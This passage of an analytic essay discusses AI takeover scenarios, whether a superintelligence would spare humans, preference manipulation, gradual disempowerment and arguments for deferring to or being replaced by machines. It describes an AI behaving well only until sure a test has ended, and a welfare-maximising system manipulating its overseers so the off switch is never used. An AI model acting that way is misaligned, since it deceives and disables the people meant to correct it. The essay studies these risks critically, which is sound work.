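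This argument has a serious weakness, because a group can enforce property rights among its members and ignore everyone else's. European settlers in North America honoured contracts with one another while taking land from the people who already lived there. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent even though this discouraged foreigners from doing business with Portugal. They use the example to show why AI systems would need legal protection from people, but it is an equally good warning about what a superintelligence might do to human owners.

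### Observers who might punish or reward an AI

A superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth still could not be sure it was alone. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that expanding alien civilisations may exist but be so rare and so young that their light has not reached us. An AI from Earth might meet one in a few hundred million years. There could also be a rival AI in hiding, or the world might be a simulation run to test it. Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would survive a takeover relies heavily on the possibility that outsiders would reward an AI for sparing them.

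The argument needs only a small probability of punishment. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI will meet aliens who would take a thousandth of its resources as punishment for killing its makers. Its expected loss from killing them is then a millionth of its resources, a thousand times the estimated share needed to preserve Earth.

But we can make the same calculation for any observer we can imagine. The aliens might despise an AI that wasted resources on its makers, or the simulators might be looking for the most ruthless candidate. We have some reason to expect more observers to favour mercy. For example, aliens who had kept control of their own AI would probably dislike one that had killed its makers. An uncertain AI could also spare people now and change its mind later, but it could not easily undo killing them. Still, we have no evidence about how many observers of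 either kind exist.

The simulation argument is less strange for an AI than for a person, because developers do train and test AI systems in artificial environments. A system might therefore behave well until it was sure the test had ended, and it might never be sure. But if it cared only about making real steel, it might reason that nothing it did in a simulation would make much of it anyway, and so act as if the world were real.

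### Three ways to decide

Whether distant observers matter to an AI also depends on how it makes decisions. For example, a superintelligence might have the sole goal of making steel, while people in a parallel world that it can never contact have kept control of their AI. These people can predict what the steelmaker will do with 90% accuracy, and they will make 10 units of steel for it if they predict that it will spare the humans in its own world. Sparing them means the steelmaker makes 1 unit less steel itself. Philosophers call such an exchange *acausal trade*, because each side responds to a prediction about the other and neither affects the other.

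*Causal decision theory* recommends the action that would cause the best results. If the steelmaker follows this theory, it kills its humans and saves 1 unit, because nothing it does can cause anything to happen in the other world. It would spare them only if doing so could affect someone who might help or harm it, such as aliens it could meet later.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. Under this theory, the steelmaker spares its humans. If it learned that it had spared them, it would expect a 90% chance of 10 units, which is worth 8 units after subtracting the 1 unit it gives up to spare them. If it learned that it had killed them, it would expect a 10% chance of 10 units, which is worth 1 unit.

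*Functional decision theory* recommends choosing as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs, including inside an accurate prediction of you. If the people in the other world predict the steelmaker's choice by working through its reasoning, it spares its humans because that decision also settles what they predict.

Evidential decision theory could also lead an AI to kill people. Suppose that whatever makes some AI systems ruthless towards their makers also makes them good at winning wars. An AI that follows evidential decision theory would then have a reason to kill its makers, because doing so would be evidence of its own strength, even though it would not make the AI stronger. An AI that follows causal or functional decision theory would not treat that evidence as a reason to kill.

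The example assumes that the people in the other world exist, can predict a superintelligence well, and would use resources to save strangers. With these numbers, the steelmaker would need to believe the chance that all of this is true is more than one in eight. A much smaller chance would be enough if sparing people took only a billionth of its resources. But nobody knows which decision theory a superintelligence would follow, or whether it would take such a scenario seriously.

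### What could an alien check?

Aliens who wanted to reward an AI for treating its makers well would have to find out whether it had. Radio signals from Earth could show that somebody was there, but it would be much harder to tell from another star whether people were happy. The AI could kill everyone and fake the signals, or alter people's brains so that they always said they were content. Aliens who expected this would ignore the evidence, so the AI would have no reason to provide any.

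The AI might try to win the aliens' trust by inviting inspectors and leaving records that were hard to forge. The argument is attractive because sparing people would take only a billionth of the AI's resources. But a dishonest AI could easily give up that much too, so aliens would learn very little from this about whether they could trust it. Treating people much more generously would be better evidence, but it would use more resources.

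Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems might instead inspect each other's minds, which would make their treatment of humans less important as evidence. But an AI might refuse to let a stranger inspect its mind, because a more advanced AI could use the inspection to find its weaknesses.

### Letters to a future AI

Several people have addressed arguments of this kind directly to future AI systems. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2017) gave an AI practical reasons not to exterminate humanity, which he hoped it would read early in its development. Miller and three co-authors (2023) made a similar plea in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. Chakrabarti's letter updates that appeal, and he hopes it will end up in training data.

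Chakrabarti also gives reasons for an AI to spare humans that do not depend on aliens. People might prove useful later, and recreating them could take more resources than keeping them alive. They might only appear helpless, because a developer could have hidden a safeguard from the AI. An AI that spread between the stars could not control its distant copies, because no signal travels faster than light. If those copies developed goals of their own, a custom against killing one's maker might protect the original AI.

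A published rebuttal, also addressed to AI, accepts that some of these are reasons to keep a few humans but denies that they justify keeping billions, just as saving the sloth does not require a billion sloths. It suggests keeping a few thousand people in a space station, where the AI could switch off the air if they caused trouble. It argues that billions of people on Earth would be too dangerous because they would never stop trying to regain power. It also compares the warnings about traps and simulations to religious threats.

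The point about numbers is the strongest part of the rebuttal, and it applies to observers too. An AI that wanted to impress aliens would need to keep only as many people alive as the aliens insisted on, and it would not have to give those people freedom or comfort unless somebody checked. A reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worried that such letters might reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of suffering, because he was not sure any of their arguments gave an AI a reason to make people's lives worth living.

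## What happens to people who adapt to an optimising system

Even if an optimising system keeps people alive, they will change as they adapt to it. Suppose such a system runs a country and gives everyone a flat, enough food and an assistant that plans their day. Every month it asks them to rate their lives out of ten. Ana wants to open a bakery, but the system refuses because a factory can make bread with less energy. She rates her life at 4. Over the next two years she tells herself that bakers get up too early and worry about money. She stops wanting the bakery and rates her life at 8.

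Ana's score has doubled, although the system has not given her what she asked for. It may treat the new score as evidence that it was right to refuse her, and refuse the next baker too. Her brother adapts differently. He notices that people with regular habits get the larger flats, so he stops seeing the friends who keep him up late.

An ordinary proxy fails because it leaves out something people want. Ana's rating may be honest, but she now judges her life by a different standard, so we can't simply compare the 8 with the 4.

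### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call Ana's new preference *adaptive*, meaning she formed it by adjusting to limited options. Jon Elster's standard example is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts this with deliberately changing what you want. If Ana had thought about it and chosen to want less, as the Stoics advised, the new preference would be her own. If her preference changed without her noticing, because she couldn't have a bakery, it is weaker evidence of what is good for her.

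The economist Amartya Sen used cases like this to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. People who have been poor for a long time may learn to want only what seems possible, and so report being content while they are hungry or ill. Sen proposed looking instead at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed capabilities that every society should guarantee, including some control over one's political and material surroundings.

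Theories of welfare disagree about Ana:

- If welfare is pleasant experience, she is better off at 8 than at 4, provided she really feels better.
- If welfare is getting what you currently want, she is also better off.
- If welfare is getting what you would want with good information and no manipulation, we need to know whether she would still turn down a bakery if she could have one.
- If welfare consists of capabilities, she has gained little, because she still cannot open a bakery.

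Some adaptive preferences deserve trust. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love rowing isn't deceiving herself. The concept is also easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to overrule contented people can claim that they have merely adapted. A superintelligence could claim this about people who were happy without its help. Adaptation is a good reason to examine the options people had, while still taking what they say seriously.

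In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) describes the same difficulty in economic terms. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, economists can use the neighbours' own preferences to calculate how much compensation would make up for the harm. Perrier uses the term *manipulation externality* for cases in which one party deliberately changes how another forms preferences and no price or right accounts for this. Compensation is then much harder to calculate, because the preferences that economists would use to calculate it have themselves been damaged. The term excludes changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information.

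### Whose preferences count, before or after?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this into a mathematical model. In the usual model of an AI agent, the agent's actions move the world from one state to another, and a single fixed function scores each move. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a now changes both the world s and the person:

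(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with score R_θ(s, a, s′)

Since each θ has its own scoring function, two versions of the same person can score the same action differently. If one plan is best according to every version the person could become, the system can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which version's scores the system should use.

In one example, Bob wants a recommendation system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. As a believer, though, he would want to see them all the time. The first conspiracy theory he is shown scores −100, because he is not yet a believer, and every later one scores +100, so the total reaches +100 after three and keeps rising. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's approval at each moment will therefore turn him into a believer.

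In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. The table lists eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and a problem with each.

| Whose judgment the system maximises | Where this goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. |
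| The person at the end | It has even more reason to convert Bob, because his original objection no longer counts. |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one. It also pushes Derek into a life he hates. |
| The person they would have become without the system | It cannot help people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. |
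| The person at each moment, with a ban on changing how their preferences develop | In most of the examples, the system may do nothing at all. |
| The person now, with no thought for the future | It feeds people clickbait, which they enjoy briefly and then resent. |
| One version that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version may still turn the person into a different one, as with Derek. |
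| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | With Bob, the system may do nothing at all. |

Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first row of this table. Standard training on human feedback resembles the second, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Making a system plan less far ahead would remove some of its incentives to influence people, since the benefits of influence often take time to appear. But the system would also fail to account for long-term harm, as the clickbait example shows. Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one after leaving it. If the changed person would approve more on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that maximises the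 sum of approval at each moment will change the person, as long as it plans far enough ahead. A superintelligence might plan millions of years ahead, so even a small gain in average approval could be enough.

These are toy examples, and the model does not let people state directly how they would like to change. Someone who hires a piano teacher or a therapist is asking to be influenced, and the criterion in the last row of the table allows this when every version of the person would welcome it. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This is encouraging for an AI assistant that people can dismiss, but less so for a superintelligence, because a friend who helps badly can do only limited damage and is easier to get away from.

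### How institutions could stop needing people

People could also lose their influence without any system trying to change them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. If AI removes that dependence, Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate control to weaken too.

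**The economy.** Around 60% of US output is paid to workers, and around 70% of output is consumer spending. Companies supply coffee because people earn money and spend some of it on coffee. If machines do the work and wages fall, coffee drinkers will have a smaller share of the economy's money, and companies will have more reason to serve whoever has the rest, including other automated companies. Strikes will also lose force once employers can replace strikers with machines. Companies and students will have less reason to invest in skills that machines may soon take over, which will make people easier to replace.

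Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute disempowerment*. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy.

Until recently, culture needed human minds to spread. A recipe or a way of settling disputes could spread because it helped the people who used it, and an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and pass them on to other AI systems. An idea that spreads this way could harm people much more without dying out.

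An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody, sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Human culture might still flourish in a world of machine culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

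**The state.** Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law. A government that lives on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their discretion when a rule is cruel. An automated state could tax machines and use machines to police protests and interpret its laws. States that live on oil revenue are already a milder version of this, and they often respond less to their citizens.

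These changes can reinforce each other. If the government replaced lost wages by paying everyone an income, people would depend on it for money at a time when it no longer relied on their taxes. Companies that profit from automation could also use some of their profits to lobby against limits on AI.

### Would people let this happen?

One objection is that people would notice this process and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that most steps would benefit whoever took them, and that companies or countries that refused would fall behind. This is a good reason to expect pressure to take those steps, but it doesn't show that coordination will fail. They accept that people can still intervene. Their suggestions include measuring how many decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of important ones, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But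 they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Another objection is that people could keep their power by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with great wealth but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment, since the aristocrats did not starve.

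Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil revenue doesn't always undermine democracy. This suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. But Norway still depends on Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the police, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a state that didn't depend on its people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stopped before machines could do most work, the economy and the state would still need people. A later interruption, however, might only pause the process, because institutions could keep using the machines they already had. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore more convincing about what would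 happen if machines could replace people almost everywhere than about whether or when they will.

### The few people who can overrule the system

*The Veto Variable* argues that giving the system a goal of human welfare would protect people from being killed but might not protect their power to overrule it. Killing people would work against that goal. However, the system can still gain by making sure that nobody ever uses the off switch, and it may not have to harm anyone much to do this.

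Usually, only a small fraction of the people whose welfare counts can overrule the system. Suppose 300 officials in our country, one in 100,000 of the population, can stop it. If the system manipulates them into never intervening, and each official loses all their welfare, total welfare falls by only about one part in 100,000. If their interventions would otherwise have reduced the total welfare the system could achieve by 1%, the manipulation gains about a thousand times as much welfare as it loses.

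In general, the welfare goal deters manipulation only if

N ≤ μ × ρ

N is the system's gain from manipulating its overseers, minus the effort and the risk of being caught, as a share of everything its goal could achieve. ρ is the overseers' share of the population, and μ is the share of an overseer's welfare that the manipulation destroys. The paper assumes about 20,000 overseers worldwide, working in AI laboratories and regulators, which makes ρ about 2.5 in a million. Even if manipulation destroyed all of an overseer's welfare (μ = 1), the goal would deter it only when N was below 2.5 in a million.

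The result depends on how the goal defines welfare. If the definition includes control over one's environment, one of Nussbaum's capabilities, everyone loses some welfare when the system manipulates the officials. In our example, a 2% loss for each citizen would outweigh a 1% gain. An absolute rule against manipulating overseers would also prevent the manipulation. A system might also be deterred if it had to mislead the whole public to influence the officials, because that would harm many more people.

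The argument also assumes that the system expects no benefit from human correction. If it expects people to catch its mistakes, or is unsure what they want and treats their interventions as evidence, it has a reason to preserve their ability to intervene. The paper does not show that manipulation would benefit the system, because that depends on how hard people are to manipulate and how likely they are to notice.

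The officials might also stop intervening because the system has earned their trust. *The Veto Variable* distinguishes trust from capture by the reason the officials stopped. If they had accurate information and could still use the switch, the decision was their own. If the system had hidden or distorted what they saw, the switch no longer worked as a safeguard. An outsider who saw only that the officials left the switch alone could not tell which had happened.

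### What studies of reliance have found

People already adapt to AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence. One of the clearest measurements of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

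The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

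This result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and a missed adenoma can harm a patient. But the study didn't randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the patients or something else may have differed between them. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would last. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since published a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which covers doctors with different levels of experience.

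Doctors often find more adenomas while using AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, reported a detection rate of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it. The improvement was statistically significant among experts but not among less experienced doctors.

The two studies can both be right. Suppose AI adds 12.5 points when it is on, and using it leaves doctors 6 points worse when it is off. Patients would benefit on average as long as the AI was on for more than about a third of examinations. This is a rough illustration, not an estimate for any real hospital, because the numbers come from different countries and kinds of patient. But it shows how a hospital could sensibly adopt AI and still be worse off than before if it ever had to work without AI.

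### Giving decisions to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people hand over their judgment as well as their work, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a scale from none to severe.

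Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In some of the conversations found, Claude told users they were right to believe in elaborate plots against them. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer.

Milder cases were much more common in some areas of life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and seem to have sent them nearly unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs appeared in 0.048% of cases, and signs that it had distorted their actions in 0.018%. The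 true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This resembles Ana's loop and is another reason to be wary of training on users' approval. Moderate or severe potential also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

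The low rates are good evidence that most conversations with Claude do not do this kind of harm. They are weaker evidence about slow changes in a person, because the researchers examined conversations one at a time. The researchers also work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and used an Anthropic model to rate the conversations, although the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. People may also have good reasons to like being told what to do, for example when they are exhausted or know little about a subject.

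### Keeping a way back

People can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person can still decide where to go and get there. Losing a skill is more serious when people need it to check the system, make up their own minds or manage without the system. A doctor who can no longer spot adenomas will find it hard to notice when the AI misses one.

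The same tool can allow either kind of adaptation:

| Situation | Keeps skills and exit open | Removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Doctors regularly practise without AI and compare results | Doctors always use AI, and new ones never learn to work without it |
| Personal messages | Someone asks for advice, then decides what to say | Someone sends whatever the chatbot writes |
| Law | AI explains rules that people can also read for themselves | Only AI can understand the rules |
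| Ana's bakery | She can rent an oven and try | No ovens, suppliers or bakers remain |

Preserving people's ability to stop relying on an optimising system takes resources. Doctors who practise without AI may miss some adenomas that it would have found, and a small bakery uses more energy per loaf than a factory. A system that maximises detection or efficiency this year would have no reason to accept these losses unless its objective gave some weight to what happens if people need to do without it.

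Some ways of opting out also depend on other people. Ana can keep baking at home whatever her neighbours do, but she can't by herself maintain a court system that humans understand. Kulveit and colleagues add that opting out of AI becomes harder as more of social and cultural life takes place through it.

The loss of exit also makes adaptive preferences harder to detect. Two years after the refusal, the system could offer Ana a bakery to find out whether she still wants one. After twenty years, she may say no because she has forgotten how to bake and has nobody to buy flour from, and her children may say no because they have never met a baker.

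## Whether humans should serve a superintelligence or give way to it

Ana's children adapted to the system without deciding to, but some people recommend adapting on purpose. They argue that we should help a superintelligence because it may spare its helpers, that we should let it decide because it will be wiser than us, or that we should let machines replace us because machines will have better lives. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, someone who serves a machine out of fear need not think it is wise.

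### Serve it and be spared

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes the argument from prudence. It predicts that the first superintelligent machines would need a lot of money for hardware and electricity. They would earn it by running companies, which would give them a reason to cater to humans, "at least for a while". The essay presents a machine at the head of a government as a greater worry, since it could write its own laws and use torture. It ends by suggesting that the machine overlords may be good to people who work on AI.

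Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church on similar ideas. Way of the Future, which became widely known in 2017, aimed to promote a god based on AI. The church proposed on its website to keep track of who had helped with a peaceful handover of the planet, and for how long, so that machines could see who was friendly to their cause. Levandowski later closed the church but said in 2023 that he was reviving it.

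Whether service would help depends on why the system might keep people alive in the first place.

| The system | Does service change the outcome? | For whom? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent to people | No | Nobody | Not at all |
| Needs human labour | Yes | Workers it cannot yet replace, and perhaps their families | Until machines can do the work more cheaply |
| Cares slightly about people | Probably not, unless it cares more about its helpers | Everyone it cares about, whether or not they served | As long as it cares |
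| Has made a bargain it must keep | Yes, if the bargain rewards service | The people the bargain covers | As long as breaking it would hurt the system |

Serving a superintelligence helps most while it needs human labour, but much of that labour would go into building robots, so working diligently would shorten the time that human servants are needed. A system that cares slightly about people would also have little reason to favour those who had helped it.

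Levandowski's record would matter only to a system that rewards past conduct. Once a superintelligence has won, it has already benefited from people's help, and rewarding them would use resources for no further benefit. It might still reward them if it wanted to recruit other helpers later, or if its training had given it something like gratitude. Otherwise, the record would mainly identify people who are willing to change sides.

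Even if the system did reward its helpers, people could end up worse off by competing to help it. Suppose 10,000 engineers are deciding whether to work for a system that might take over. The chance of a takeover is 20% if they all refuse and 80% if they all help, and each engineer who helps adds an equal share of the difference. Everyone survives if there is no takeover. If there is one, helpers have a 50% chance of survival and everyone else has a 10% chance. With these invented numbers, an engineer's chance of survival is:

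| | The other engineers refuse | The other engineers help |
|---|---|---|
| This engineer refuses | 82% | 28% |
| This engineer helps | 90% | 60% |

Each engineer does better by helping, whatever the others do. But if they all help, their chance of survival falls from 82% to 60%, and everyone else's falls from 82% to 28%. The engineers would do better to agree that nobody will help, if they could enforce the agreement. The example assumes that the system keeps its promise to its helpers, which favours the case for serving it.

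### Roko's basilisk

A harsher version of the argument replaces the reward with a threat. In 2010, Roko, a user of the web forum LessWrong, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help build it. This became known as *Roko's basilisk*, after the mythical reptile that kills with a look, because the threat applies only to people who have heard of it. The Edge essay calls a version of this scenario unlikely but terrifying. It adds that if you take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation, the machine might be running this world to torture people who did not help.

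The main reason to doubt the threat is that carrying it out cannot change the past. Suppose a superintelligence would have gained 100 units of steel by existing a year earlier, and punishing everyone who failed to help would use up 1 unit. By the time it can punish anyone, it has either gained the 100 units or not. If it follows causal decision theory, it will keep the 1 unit and punish no one. A dictator who shoots deserters can't undo their desertion either, but he can deter the remaining soldiers from deserting. A superintelligence that no longer needs human help would gain nothing from such deterrence.

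A system that follows functional decision theory might punish people for not helping it if they could accurately predict that choice and would help because of the prediction. But nobody today can predict a particular superintelligence's decisions in that much detail. And if people ignore such threats, the system gains nothing from a policy of punishing them.

Many different superintelligences are also possible, and one might punish people who had helped a rival. We can't obey every such threat, and we have no evidence about which to take seriously. Obeying one would make it more likely that somebody builds the machine that would carry it out.

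### Let the wiser system decide

The case for deference rests on the lives it could save, not on fear. About 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Governments start wars and ignore famines. If a system could make much better decisions, every month that humans insisted on making their own would cause deaths.

The economist Jakub Growiec can see only one good future under a superintelligence, in which it pursues humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster and had become the people they would like to be, as far as their wishes then agreed. In this future, the superintelligence keeps improving its understanding of what people want and never drifts towards increasing its own control at their expense.

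Growiec thinks no existing religion or philosophy describes human volition completely, so a system that strictly followed one doctrine would eventually go wrong. He would accept a voluntary handover only if people could prove beyond any doubt that the system's goals fully matched their volition and would stay that way. He does not know how anyone could achieve this.

He also suspects that humanity's volition includes a refusal to lose control. If so, even a bloodless and comfortable takeover would go against it. A system that did what people wanted would then leave important decisions to them, and would be wrong to accept their complete deference.

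This is the least certain part of his account. Growiec's evidence is that people constantly try to control their surroundings, their health and their resources. But they may want control mainly as a means to other things. Someone who saves money because she is afraid of going hungry might not miss the money if food were guaranteed for life. Growiec observes that almost everything we know about humanity's ultimate wishes comes from its instrumental goals, which would fit nearly any ultimate wish. He also says he cannot prove that people would always refuse to give up control.

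### Advice and the power to refuse

People can get most of the benefit of a wiser system by taking its advice. If it designs a vaccine, doctors can test and use it without giving the system the power to vaccinate people by force. A patient under anaesthetic does give up the power to refuse, but only for a few hours, after agreeing to the operation, and with other people in the room who could stop the operation.

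People who keep the power to refuse will sometimes reject good advice. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 plans, of which one would do 5,000 units of harm and the rest would each do 1 unit of good. People can't identify the harmful plan, so they refuse the 100 that worry them most and give up about 100 units of good. This is worthwhile if they have more than about a 2% chance of catching the harmful plan. Refusing 100 plans at random would give them a 1% chance, so they need to choose only a little more than twice as well as random.

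So people can be much less wise than the system and still make useful refusals, as long as its rare mistakes are bad enough. But if people have no idea which plans are dangerous, refusing plans does more harm than good in this example. The system might also manipulate the people who hold the veto, as *The Veto Variable* argues.

We also need stronger evidence to justify giving up control to a system than to justify taking its advice. We can test its advice on a small problem and stop if the results are bad, but if we tested what it would do once nobody could stop it, we would get the results too late to act on them.

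Some decisions also depend on more than expertise. A superintelligence might know exactly how much electricity a dam would produce and how many homes it would flood, but the people who live in the valley could still have the right to decide whether to accept the loss. If somebody built the system to favour their own answer, deferring to it would mean deferring to them. Growiec expects the decision to launch a superintelligence to fall to one of a handful of unusual people, such as the head of a technology company or a leading politician, and he thinks some of them may want to make their own preferences permanent.

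### Machines as heirs

Successionists want machines to take over mainly because of the qualities the machines would have, not out of obedience to them. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec presented intelligent machines as descendants that would inherit humanity's culture instead of its genes. Parents generally hope their children will outlive and surpass them, and he thought people could feel the same way about machines.

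In an interview with Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so there is no agreement on how to run the world. He expects that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. On his account, the successors could include augmented humans as well as AI.

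The weakest step in the argument is concluding that, because there is no single authority, nobody can prevent succession. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer even though there was no world government. Stopping superintelligence would be much harder, because AI is far more valuable than those chemicals, but that doesn't make it impossible. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good, any more than the inevitability of death makes death good.

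Sutton gives a separate reason to welcome it. Plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people understand what they design and can improve it deliberately. He considers the arrival of designed intelligence one of the four great stages of the universe, along with stars, planets and life. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he says we should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring or be horrified by them.

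Patel replied that being related to our successors is not enough, because the Nazis were human and we would not want to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said that any change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his view that succession will happen whatever people want, since many people would not have chosen it.

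The philosopher Nick Land takes the more extreme view that what others call instrumental goals, such as survival, efficiency and resources, are the only terminal goals that matter, and that the greatest of them is intelligence improving itself. He thinks every terminal goal nature has produced is an exaggerated instrumental one. A taste for sugar, for example, began as a way of getting energy. He also thinks an AI that pursued any other goal would lose to one that pursued only greater intelligence.

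But a system that wants to make steel also has a reason to become more intelligent, and it can put off making steel until it has beaten its rivals. It would fall behind only if it put too many resources into steel too early. Land also assumes that whatever wins is worth having. Cancer cells outcompete healthy ones, but that does not make cancer the purpose of the body. If people or machines could stop the competition, they could keep other goals.

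Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, welcomes only some kinds of successor to humanity. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he defines a "worthy successor" as a being that surpasses the whole human species in ability, intelligence and survival, and "(subsequently)" in moral value. In a conversation with Wright (2026), he discussed scenarios to avoid. The word "subsequently" is the weak point in his definition, because a machine could be better than people at surviving and at everything else without feeling anything. It is unclear why filling the galaxy with copies of such a machine would be good.

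In an interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. The title suggests that, for Rees, whether people should step aside depends on whether the machines are conscious.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes the most careful argument for replacement, starting from what we owe to future generations. It assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. It also assumes that leaving out human flaws such as cruelty and ageing will be fairly easy.

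Most people think it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for a small economic gain if future generations would suffer badly. But a different energy policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the warming would not have existed under that policy. If their lives are worth living, we can't easily explain the wrong by saying that warming the planet harmed them. Shiller thinks it is still wrong, because we have reason to prefer a future in which whoever exists is better off.

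He argues that we then also have reason to make the future much better if the sacrifice is comparatively small. When our choices determine who will exist, he sees no clear line between making future lives worse and failing to make them better. If artificial minds would have much better lives than human children and use resources more efficiently, people should put the resources into artificial minds and let humanity die out.

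Shiller rules out force and mass suicide. Instead, each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the final people would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that this would be the good and decent thing for humanity to do, but not that anyone has a duty to do it or should be stopped from having children.

He also considers improving humans instead. He expects repairing a body that evolution produced to be harder than designing a new being, and even a perfected human would need food and space. If human existence adds valuable diversity to the world, he thinks a token number of people in small communities would be enough.

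Shiller's argument is strongest against people who accept his assumptions and already make sacrifices for the distant future. But it works only if the sacrifice is small, and for many people the loss of their grandchildren and of human culture would be enormous. Shiller attributes their attachment to these things partly to bias in favour of our own species. Even so, it would be odd to measure a sacrifice without counting what the people making it care about most.

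### Minds that gain more from resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) list nine ways in which digital minds could gain more welfare than humans from the same resources, and explain why the gap could be huge. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a *super-beneficiary*. The table combines some of the nine ways.

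| Advantage | How it could arise | Theories of welfare it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One mind could become millions as fast as people can build hardware | Nearly all |
| Low living costs | A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine | Nearly all |
| Speed | A fast mind could live through thousands of years in one calendar year | Nearly all |
| Better experiences | Designers could remove boredom and make pleasure more frequent or intense | Pleasant experience |
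| Different preferences | A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or might want things with superhuman strength | Satisfied preferences |
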